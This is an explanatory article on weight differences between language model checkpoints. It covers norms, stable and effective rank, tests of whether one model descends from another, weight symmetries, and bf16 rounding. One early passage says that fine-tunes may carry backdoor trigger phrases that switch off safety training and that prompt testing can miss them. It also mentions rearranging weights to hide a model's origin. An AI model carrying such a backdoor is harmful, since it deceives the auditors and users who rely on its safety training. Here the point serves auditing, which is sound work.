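# Telling a small fine-tune from a large rewrite by comparing a neural network's weights

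## What a weight difference is and what it can be asked

A weight difference is the result of subtracting one trained neural network's weights from another's, number by number. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how the network turns an input into an output. Developers usually train a finished model further, for example to follow instructions or write code. The difference between the weights before and after contains everything that the extra training changed. It is hard to interpret because it consists of billions of numbers, and few of them mean anything on their own.

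People who study weight differences mostly want to know two things. The first is whether the further training was a small, structured update or a rewrite, meaning an update comparable in size to the original weights that also replaces their leading directions. The second is whether a small change in the weights means a small change in behaviour. Both mathematics and experiment show that it does not reliably mean this.

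### Weights as matrices

Most of a network's weights are in matrices. A matrix $W$ multiplies a vector $a$, a list of numbers that represents what the network has computed so far, to give another vector, $Wa$. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

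In most current models, these two parts hold seven matrices per layer, four in attention and three in the MLP. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on each other token, the value matrix determines what information moves between them, and the output matrix carries the result back into the running vector. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes these roles in detail. In the MLP, the gate and up matrices each turn the token's vector into a new, typically wider one. The network applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the up matrix's output. The down matrix then returns the product to the original width. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) gives the formula.

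So a weight difference is a set of a few hundred differences, one for each matrix. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured all seven matrices in every layer, for a total of 168 in a model with half a billion weights and 252 in one with eight billion. A single figure for a whole model is usually an average over a set like this.

### Kinds of further training

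Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, producing a base model. The training that follows is usually much shorter. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more selective text, then on long documents. For the 32-billion-weight version, these stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. The gap can be far wider. By Türkoğlu's figures, post-training for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, took under 2% of the computation that pretraining used. Ettinger and colleagues also released their checkpoints, each a saved copy of all the network's weights at one moment of training, so anyone can compute the weight difference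 for each stage.

*WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, lists three main methods of post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given example answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely while limiting how far the model drifts from a fixed reference copy.
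- Reinforcement learning (RL fine-tuning) has the model write its own answers and trains on the scores that a reward gives them. The reward may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a simple check that a sum came out right.

Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-token prediction, using new text and often a lot of it. It is a common way to make specialist models for code or mathematics.

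LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts what form the weight change can take, and it works with any of these training signals. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the new matrix is $W' = W + \gamma BA$ with $\gamma$ a constant, in the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers where full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million, and the change uses at most 16 independent directions. Full fine-tuning has no such cap, so one has to measure how many directions it uses.

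### The update and its singular values

The update, written $\Delta W$, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the matrix it started from. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from a one-line identity that explains why it is worth looking at:

$$W_{\text{new}}\,a - W_{\text{old}}\,a = \Delta W\,a$$

The update is a matrix that acts on the same vectors as the original weight matrix. Multiplying the update by an input gives the exact change in the matrix's output for that input. In a deep network, however, the input has usually changed as well, because training also changed the earlier layers.

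The standard tool for taking a matrix apart is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions. The matrix maps each $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$ and scales it by a factor $\sigma_i$, the singular value. The $u_i$ are also perpendicular to each other. The singular values are listed from largest to smallest by convention.

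A 2×2 example is small enough to do by hand. Take

$$W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 2.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update maps the vector (1, 1), which has length √2, to (0.6, 0), which has length 0.6, so it scales the vector's length by a factor of 0.424. It maps (1, −1) to (0, 0.2), a factor of 0.141. The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, so these are the singular directions, with $\sigma_1 = 0.424$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.141$. The usual measures can be calculated from these two numbers.

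The **Frobenius norm** measures the overall size of the update. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01) = √0.20 ≈ 0.447. The squared singular values give the same total, 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. The old matrix has a Frobenius norm of √(16 + 9) = 5, so the relative change is 0.447 / 5, or about 9%.

**Spectral norm.** This is the largest singular value, 0.424, the most the matrix can stretch any input.

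The **stable rank** is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, here 0.20 / 0.18 = 1.11. The ordinary rank of this matrix is 2 because both singular values are nonzero, but the stable rank is close to 1 because one direction holds 90% of the squared size. Ordinary rank is nearly useless on real updates, since a tiny disturbance can change it. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives an example in which each singular value is half the one before. The matrix has full rank however large it is, yet its stable rank never exceeds 4/3.

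**Effective rank** is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum. Here the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, their entropy is 0.562, and the effective rank is 1.75. This is well above the same matrix's stable rank of 1.11 because effective rank gives more weight to the weaker direction. On matrices with thousands of directions, the two measures can differ considerably.

**Subspace overlap** compares the old matrix with the new one, without using the update. The strongest input direction of $W_{\text{old}}$ is (1, 0). In $W_{\text{new}}$ it has turned by about 9 degrees, and the matching output direction by about 7. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, which is 0.98 here. A value of 1 means no turning, and 0 means both directions have turned by a right angle. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison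 with the 32 strongest directions at once.

By these figures, the toy fine-tune is a small update with one dominant direction, and it leaves the old structure almost intact. For a real matrix, such figures mean little without a noise baseline, which is the value of the same measure for a random matrix of the same shape and, if the measure depends on scale, the same magnitude.

### Three things "well-behaved" can mean

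It is tempting to call a fine-tune like the toy one well-behaved. The word covers at least three properties, and they come apart.

Calling a fine-tune small can mean that the weights moved little, or that the pretrained structure survived, so that the strongest directions of the old weight matrices are still the strongest directions of the new ones. The two tend to go together, but Turkoglu and colleagues found that random updates left the strongest directions far more intact than real fine-tuning updates of the same size. You therefore can't tell from how far the weights moved how much of the old structure is left. Surviving structure can also mean that the model has not yet learned the new task.

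The third property is that the model's behaviour outside the trained task did not change. This is what most people care about, but no measurement of the weights can show it directly. In Altaf's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, the instruction-tuned release scores 64.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, against 59.5% for the base model (each with the style of prompt that suits it). But its perplexity on Wikipedia text rises from 18.1 to 50.1, which means it is much worse at predicting what comes next. The weights moved only modestly, as the update was between 1% and 13% of their size in the seven base-and-instruct pairs that Altaf compared, including this one. Whether the worse prediction counts as damage depends on the user. Someone chatting with the model may never notice it, but someone who uses the model to score how natural a passage sounds has lost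 most of the ability they need.

### Who needs the answer, and the order of work

Auditors of released models perhaps have the most pressing need for weight comparison. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B available for download in July 2025, and developers often release weights without the training data. A fine-tune may contain a backdoor, a trigger phrase that switches off the model's safety training, and an auditor who tests only ordinary prompts will probably never enter that phrase. The auditor can compute the weight difference without the training data, as long as the starting model is public.

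Developers have an easier task because they have the data and can run any tests they like. They worry about forgetting. Türkoğlu describes how reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests, an effect known as the alignment tax. Mixing pretraining updates back in recovered some of the lost performance, but translation was one of the skills that stayed worse.

One hypothesis about fine-tuning is that post-training mostly teaches a model a style of answering. If so, we might expect it to make small, structured changes to the weights. In related work on satellite imagery models, Turkoglu and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning reuses what the model learned in pretraining or relearns the task from a convenient starting point.

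For all of them, it helps to determine early whether the change is a small fine-tune or a large rewrite. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, point out that if a difference is large enough to turn a random network into a trained one, asking about the difference amounts to asking about the whole model. Comparing weights therefore saves work only when most of the old model is still there.

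A sensible order of work has six steps.

1. **Check descent.** Subtraction works on any two matrices of the same shape, related or not. Confirm that the second model really started from the first.
2. **Measure size.** Compute the relative change and the spectral norm, and count how many entries changed at all. Many released weights are in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant bits, and its rounding can hide a small change or distort it.
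3. **Measure directions.** Compute the stable rank and effective rank of the update, each beside its noise baseline.
4. **Measure preserved structure.** Compute the subspace overlap between the old and new matrices.
5. **Combine.** A small update with a few dominant directions and high overlap is the structured case, and a large one with low overlap is a rewrite. Plenty of real models fall in between.
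6. **Test behaviour.** Run both models on the same inputs, including inputs far from the trained task, and compare what comes out. A common yardstick is the KL divergence, which measures how much one model's output probabilities differ from the other's.

The first step is to check whether one model descends from the other, because a mistake there makes every later number meaningless. The first five steps need only the two sets of weights and some arithmetic. Testing behaviour takes more work and depends on choosing the right inputs, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger cannot count on doing.

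## Checking that one model descends from the other

The weight difference between two unrelated models can look just like a fine-tune. Altaf found such a pair among published checkpoints. Their difference had a few dominant directions, as real updates do, and no rank measure would have revealed that the models were unrelated.

### The cosine check

The simplest check is the cosine similarity between the old and new versions of each matrix. Treat each matrix as one long list of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two Frobenius norms:

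$$\cos(W_{\text{old}}, W_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\sum_{ij} W_{\text{old},ij}\, W_{\text{new},ij}}{\lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F\, \lVert W_{\text{new}}\rVert_F}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical matrices and nearly 0 for unrelated ones, where about half of the products of matching entries are negative and cancel the positive ones. For two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices with independent random entries, the cosine is rarely more than 0.001 away from zero.

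This check is best done matrix by matrix, since a model can inherit some parts and not others. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B probably shares its embedding layer and some attention matrices with Mistral-7B, but not the whole network. The gains of the normalisation layers are best left out, because they are mostly positive and so have a high cosine similarity between any two models.

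In October 2026, Altaf reported cosines of 0.99 or more for all seven base-and-instruct pairs he compared. Three specialist models from Alibaba, one for maths and two for code, had cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with their base models, because Alibaba had trained them on far more data. Even these values are hundreds of times larger than chance would produce, so a cutoff such as 0.9 would wrongly reject all three as descendants.

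The size of the difference is a much worse guide to ancestry. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by about √2 times that norm, or 141%. The maths specialist differs from its base by 156%, so by size alone it looks less related to its base than an unrelated model would.

For small updates, the cosine and the relative change provide much the same information. If the update is perpendicular to the original weights and has relative size $r$, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A 13% update then gives a cosine of 0.992, which is why ordinary instruction tuning barely lowers it.

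The check doesn't require downloading either model in full. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reads 32 blocks of 16,384 entries from each matrix. The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so they are the same in any two models with matching shapes. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. A copy of Mistral-7B compressed to roughly four bits per weight had an estimated cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

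### The OLMo 2 mismatch

Altaf's misleading pair came from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* lists the SFT model directly below a base model and describes the main version of that base model as the final checkpoint. Anyone who wanted the SFT update would naturally subtract the base model's weights from the SFT model's.

The cosine between those two models is 0.00 across all 112 matrices. The stable rank of their difference, as a fraction of the maximum possible, is 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the true SFT update and 0.336 for random noise, so someone who looked only at the singular values would have no reason to doubt that one model descends from the other.

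Altaf found the real parent among the intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 pretrained the model on 4 trillion tokens and then "mid-trained" it on another 50 billion. It ran this second stage three times and published the checkpoints as branches, alternative versions that users have to request by name. When Altaf compared the SFT weights with these runs, the cosine was 0.991 for the first two and 0.995 for the final checkpoint of the third. This agrees with the model card, where Ai2 describes the first two runs as exploratory and reports using only the third, without merging. Measured from that checkpoint, the SFT update is 9.8% of the size of the weights.

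The two exploratory runs also pass a 0.99 threshold, although neither is the parent. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.991 corresponds to a relative change of about 13.5%, against 10% for 0.995. Subtracting the wrong model's weights would therefore have made the fine-tune look about a third larger than it was. When several candidates pass, the one with the highest cosine is the best guess, and that guess is worth checking against the developer's own account.

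Altaf concluded that the listed base model and the SFT model don't even share an initialisation, the random weights from which training starts. He had not confirmed the cause with Ai2, and the model card gives no explanation. In principle, a cosine can also be zero because one model is a rearranged copy of the other.

### Different weights, same function

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first matrix computes the hidden units, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the second matrix combines the results. Here are two such networks:

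$$A:\; W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B:\; W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 2), network A's hidden units are 3 and 2, and its output is 1·3 + 2·2 = 7. Network B's hidden units are 2 and 3, and its output is 2·2 + 1·3 = 7. The outputs agree for every input, because B is just A with its hidden units swapped. But subtracting the first matrices gives

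$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of this difference is √20 ≈ 4.47, and A's first matrix has norm √10 ≈ 3.16. The relative change is 141% and the cosine is 0, just as for two unrelated matrices of equal norm. The difference also has only one nonzero singular value, so its stable rank is 1. By these measures the update is very large and perfectly structured, but it doesn't change the network's output.

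Rescaling works similarly. If we multiply the top row of A's first matrix by 10 and divide the first entry of its second matrix by 10, the output is still 7, because ReLU preserves the factor of 10 and the division cancels it.

Changes of this kind are called symmetries, and transformers have many of them. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give formulas for the main ones. In the notation used here, where a matrix multiplies the vector to its right, they are:

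| Part of the network | Change | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of MLP hidden units | $PW_{\text{gate}}$ and $PW_{\text{up}}$ | $W_{\text{down}}P^{\top}$ |
| Scale of MLP hidden units | $SW_{\text{up}}$ | $W_{\text{down}}S^{-1}$ |
| Queries and keys in one attention head | $MW_Q$ | $M^{-\top}W_K$ |
| Values and outputs in one attention head | $NW_V$ | $W_O N^{-1}$ |
| Coordinates of the running vector | $GW$ for every matrix that writes to it | $WG^{\top}$ for every matrix that reads from it |

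$P$ reorders the units, $S$ multiplies each unit by its own nonzero factor, $M$ and $N$ are any invertible matrices, and $G$ is a rotation or reflection. Whole attention heads can also change places.

The query and key matrices have so much freedom because attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, in which $M$ cancels. Some methods of encoding word position restrict which $M$ are possible. The rotation $G$ works because RMSNorm, the normalisation step in most current models, only rescales a vector according to its length, which a rotation doesn't change. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so one first has to fold those gains into the next matrix.

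*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) arranges symmetries in a hierarchy from reordering, through sparse weighted mixing and rotation, to arbitrary invertible matrices. Methods that search only for reorderings will miss the other symmetries.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle a network. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain why in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. Moving the weights along a continuous symmetry leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero and training doesn't push the weights that way. The argument is exact only for idealised optimisers and does not fully cover AdamW, which is very common, but their method still recognises models after trillions of tokens of further AdamW training.

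Rearrangement mostly happens after training, either deliberately, to hide where a model came from, or as a side effect of changing file formats. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the standard converter to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, reorders the query and key rows of Llama-family models. They had to undo the reordering before the compressed Mistral copy would match its parent.

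### Aligning two models before subtracting

If the raw cosine is already high, subtract the weights as they are. Fitting a rotation at that point would only absorb part of the genuine update. Alignment is for pairs with a cosine near zero where there is some other reason to suspect a connection. Li and Shen describe a method that uses only the weights:

1. Fold the normalisation gains into the matrices that follow them.
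2. Collect the embeddings and all the matrices that read from or write to the running vector, and find the single rotation that brings one model's set closest to the other's. An SVD gives the answer directly.
3. Pair up the attention heads by comparing their query-key and value-output products, then solve for the remaining $M$ and $N$ within each head.
4. Pair up the MLP hidden units so that the total similarity of their weights is as high as possible.
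5. Repeat, because the rotation and the pairings depend on one another.

After that, subtraction makes sense only if the recomputed cosine is clearly above chance. Rescaling can come last and probably matters little. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) rescales after rotation and reports that the fitted factor is usually close to 1.

A shortcut for attention is to compare the products $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_OW_V$ instead of the separate matrices. This removes the ambiguity inside each head, but not the ambiguity from rotating the whole running vector. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) takes this approach to merging models.

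A good fit after alignment is weak evidence of descent, because alignment searches for resemblance and will find some in any pair. Li and Shen used gradient descent to tune the symmetries of both models in a pair. They could then blend language models of 160 million weights with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting Wikipedia text, even though the models had been trained independently.

### Vocabularies, tied embeddings and merged adapters

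**Changed vocabularies.** The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If a developer adds tokens, the shapes no longer match, and if the developer switches tokenizers, row 500 may stand for a different piece of text. Matching rows by their text solves both problems, as long as the comparison covers only the tokens that both models have and ignores the unused rows that pad the matrix to a round size. The attention and MLP matrices are not affected, since their shapes don't depend on the vocabulary.

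A model's origin can still be detected after all its embeddings are replaced. Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, started new ones from zero with a different tokenizer, and trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens. They used the tokens shared by both tokenizers to try to match the 896 coordinates of the new embeddings to the old ones. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, only 110 coordinates matched correctly, and the result was not statistically significant. After 4.8 billion tokens, all 896 matched correctly, apparently because the inherited layers had forced the new embeddings back into the old coordinates.

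Some models, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, have tied embeddings, meaning they use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score the next token. A comparison should count that matrix once. If the fine-tuned model has two separate copies, the comparison should measure each against the shared original. Altaf leaves out embeddings and output heads, which is simpler but can miss changes. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed the embeddings by 13%, about as much as it changed the other matrices.

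**Merged adapters.** When a developer publishes a LoRA adapter separately, the update is $\gamma BA$ and no subtraction is needed. If the developer has merged the adapter into the weights, subtracting the starting model recovers the update, apart from rounding. The starting model has to be the one the adapter was made for. If the adapter was merged into an instruct model, subtracting the base model gives the adapter's update plus all of the instruction tuning.

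Merges of whole models are harder to trace. Hobbyists often blend several fine-tunes of the same base, so the merged model differs from the base by a weighted sum of their updates. Bin Adil and Aamir recover the proportions by finding the mixture of known updates that best fits this difference. For Monarch-7B, a blend of three models in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they got 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method requires a list of the right candidates. When they supplied a model's grandparents but not its parent, the fit assigned proportions to the grandparents that did not correspond to any actual merge.

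### Testing for independent training

A similarity score means little without knowing the typical score for unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated pairs.

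Even that comparison isn't conclusive. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models and found that models of different sizes from the same series have similar layer-by-layer profiles of weight size, although neither is a fine-tune of the other. A shared training recipe may be enough to produce this similarity.

Zhu and colleagues designed a test, with a known error rate, of the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so if the models are independent, shuffling one model's hidden units gives a network that training was just as likely to produce. The original order should then match the other model no better than a shuffled order does. If one model descends from the other, each hidden unit should still resemble the unit in the same position in the other model.

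The test pairs the rows of one model's up matrix one-to-one with the rows of the other's, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, converts this to a p-value for each layer, and combines the p-values across layers. A p-value is the probability of agreement at least this close if the models are independent. The false-positive rate therefore equals the threshold the user picks, provided that training treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do.

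Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. It detected all 69 related pairs, and the p-values they list for these were too small for the computer to represent (below 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models was Llemma, which was derived from Llama 2 by training on another 750 billion tokens. Comparing outputs worked much worse. Some independently trained models make predictions closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama does, even though CodeLlama was trained from Llama 2.

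Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this test. A second version pairs the two models' units twice, once by the activity the gate matrix produces and once by the activity the up matrix produces, and checks whether the two pairings agree. A shuffle has to reorder both matrices in the same way, so it can't break the agreement. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its values were close to uniform on the 141 independent model pairs, as proper p-values would be, and practically zero on all the related ones.

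As a harder check on false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts. Across four tests and four stages of training, one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05 (0.027), about what chance would give. Related models give p-values far below this, so a threshold of one in a million still detects them and avoids such false alarms.

Zhang and Goldstein's test is newer and needs only the embeddings. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's, then measures how close that rotation is to a simple reordering of the coordinates. With $n$ coordinates and a closeness score of $c$ (at most $n$), the p-value is roughly

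$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor $n!$ corrects for searching every possible reordering. On LeaFBench, a public benchmark of model pairs, the test detected every related pair with no false positives. The best earlier method in the comparison detected 99.2% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Neither test can identify the parent. Both count two fine-tunes of the same base as related, just as they do a parent and child, and Zhang and Goldstein's test also counts two models that share only their random starting weights. Both tests treat a model trained on another's outputs as independent, which is correct here because the two have no weights in common to subtract. Choosing among related models still requires release dates, documentation and a comparison of cosines, as it did for OLMo 2.

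## Measuring how much changed: norms, altered entries and rounding

The next step after confirming the parent is to measure the size of the update, either by comparing its norm with the norm of the original weights or by counting how many weights changed. The norm is the better guide because the count depends heavily on the number format in which the developer saved the model.

### Relative change

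The relative change of a matrix is

$$r = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F}$$

A matrix's Frobenius norm equals the typical size of its entries (the root mean square) times the square root of the number of entries. The update and the original matrix have the same number of entries, so that factor cancels, and the relative change is the typical movement of a weight divided by the typical size of a weight. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has entries of typical size 0.02. Its norm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If fine-tuning typically moves an entry by 0.001, the update has a norm of 1, and the relative change is 1/20, or 5%.

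Raw norms are hard to interpret because they grow with the size of the model. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the update had a norm of 10.4 across all the attention and MLP matrices. Those matrices hold about 358 million weights, so the typical weight moved by only 10.4/√358,000,000, or about 0.00055.

Relative change doesn't depend on how the update is spread over directions, so the spectral norm is worth computing too. In the 5% example, suppose both the original matrix and the update have random entries. The spectral norm, or largest singular value, of a random $n$ by $n$ matrix with entries of typical size $s$ is about $2s\sqrt{n}$, which gives 1.26 for the original and 0.063 for the update, or 5% of the original's. If the update instead has only one direction, all of its norm is in that direction, so its spectral norm is 1, or 79% of the original's. Both updates have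 a relative change of 5%, but the second can change the matrix's output about 16 times as much for the input each affects most.

A figure for a whole model also depends on how the figures for its matrices are combined. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the three MLP matrices hold 88% of the weights in each layer's seven matrices. A norm pooled over all the weights therefore mostly describes the MLP, while an average over matrices counts a small key matrix as much as a large gate matrix.

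### Typical sizes

Altaf measured 13 official pairs of checkpoints. The last column of the table gives the share of weights that have the same stored value in both checkpoints of a pair.

| Starting model → later model | Relative change | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M → instruct | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2-360M → instruct | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B → instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% |
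| Qwen2.5-1.5B → instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B base → post-trained | 12.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B base → post-trained | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B: base → SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B: SFT → DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B: DPO → RL | 0.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Coder | 89% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → Coder | 92% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → Math | 156% | 0.1% |

Across the seven base-and-instruct pairs, the relative size of the update ranges from 1% to 13%. Model size doesn't seem to matter much, since the smallest model changed by 8.1% and the largest by 8.4%. The training recipe probably matters more. Alibaba released both Qwen2.5 instruct models as part of one family, yet one update is more than six times the relative size of the other.

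In the OLMo 2 rows, SFT moved the weights by 9.8%, while DPO and RL fine-tuning each moved them by less than half a percent. If the three updates are perpendicular, their combined size is √(9.8² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 9.81%, almost the same as SFT alone. Altaf found that the update from the base model to the final instruct model was the same size as the SFT update to within 0.001. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would therefore show almost nothing of the preference training or the RL. Studying those stages requires comparing the checkpoints before and after each one.

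In the three specialists, the change in the weights was about as large as the original weights. That is large enough to count as a rewrite if the leading directions changed too.

Update size mostly reflects how long and how hard training pushed on the weights, and is a poor guide to what the model learned. In Altaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, training on Wikipedia articles gave an update of norm 12.1. Training on the same articles with the words of each scrambled, which left little to learn, gave 12.3. A DPO run on real preferences and a control run with half the preferences reversed both gave 1.37. Increasing training on Python code from about 680 optimiser steps to 1,820, with correspondingly more data, raised the norm from 6.3 to 10.1. The norm therefore grew by a factor of 1.6 for 2.7 times as many steps, which is close to the square root of 2.7, as expected if much of the movement were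 a random walk.

Some tools convert the relative change into a verdict. modeldelta, a free program that compares two checkpoints on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, uses four categories:

| modeldelta's label | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Surgical | below 1.5% |
| Standard | 1.5% to 5% |
| Heavy | 5% to 12% |
| Extreme | above 12% |

The developer describes the "standard" category as typical SFT and the "extreme" one as full rewriting, and names example models for every category except "heavy". But the developer offers no evidence that the cutoffs mark any change in how models behave, and the cutoffs fit Altaf's measurements poorly. Of his seven base-and-instruct pairs, five are "heavy", one is "surgical", one (Qwen3-0.6B, at 12.7%) is "extreme", and none is "standard". Qwen3-0.6B is an ordinary post-trained model whose weights still have a cosine of at least 0.99 with its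 base, yet it falls in the same category as a maths specialist that changed by 156%. Because the cutoffs are one developer's convention, the percentage is more useful than the label, especially when compared with percentages for models with a known history.

### Counting the weights that changed

Weightscope, another comparison tool, relies on the intuitive assumption that a small fine-tune changes few weights and a rewrite changes most of them. Its *Model diff* for Qwen2.5-0.5B and the instruct version of that model counts 483,814,955 of 494,032,768 weights as changed, or 97.93%, and classifies the pair as a "full retrain or independently trained model", with medium confidence.

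The count is sound, since the tool found 2.07% of weights unchanged and Altaf, who left out the embeddings, found 2.2%. But the conclusion is wrong, because this is an ordinary instruct model that differs from its base by 7.8%. A weight that changes by 1% counts the same as one that is completely replaced. In the table of 13 pairs, 98.5% of weights changed in Qwen3-0.6B and 99.9% in the maths specialist, even though the specialist's relative change is 12 times as large.

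Weightscope's explanation for the label is that a LoRA or a targeted fine-tune would leave most weights untouched. That is true of any matrices the LoRA skips. In the matrices it trains, however, it normally changes every entry, because the product of two thin matrices is full of nonzero numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

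This update changes every entry, even though it has only one direction and is therefore as structured as an update can be. Merging a LoRA into all of a model's matrices could easily lead to the same "full retrain" label.

Counting the changed weights does make sense for storage. Weightscope estimates that a file with only those weights and their positions would take up 2.7 GB here, compared with 942 MB for the whole model, so storing the difference that way would save no space.

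A low count of changed weights is harder to interpret than a high one. When 40% or 90% of the weights are identical in two checkpoints, the cause is usually rounding, not that training left those weights alone.

### How bf16 hides small changes

The bf16 format has 8 significant bits, so it can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.01, for example, lies between 1/128 (0.0078) and 1/64 (0.0156), where the possible values are 0.000061 apart. It is rounded to the nearest one, 0.01001.

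The stored number changes only when the weight becomes closer to a neighbouring value than to the current one. A weight in the middle of its interval has to move half the spacing between values, about 0.00003. The spacing doubles at every power of two, so this threshold grows with the weight. It is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size, and the usual rule of thumb is 1/256. By that rule, a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004, and a weight of 0.1 by about 0.0004.

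Single training steps are often much smaller than this. In Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, the explanation starts from Adam, the family of optimisers that nearly all language model developers use. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, Adam computes each step as

$$\Delta w = \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

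Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of recent gradients, and $v$ is a longer running average of their squares. For a steady gradient, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 whether the gradient is large or small, so the step is simply the learning rate. The two authors also prove that the step can never exceed

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how far back the two averages reach. This limit is 10 times the learning rate with the default settings in PyTorch, the standard software library, and 1.41 times with the settings that many language model developers prefer.

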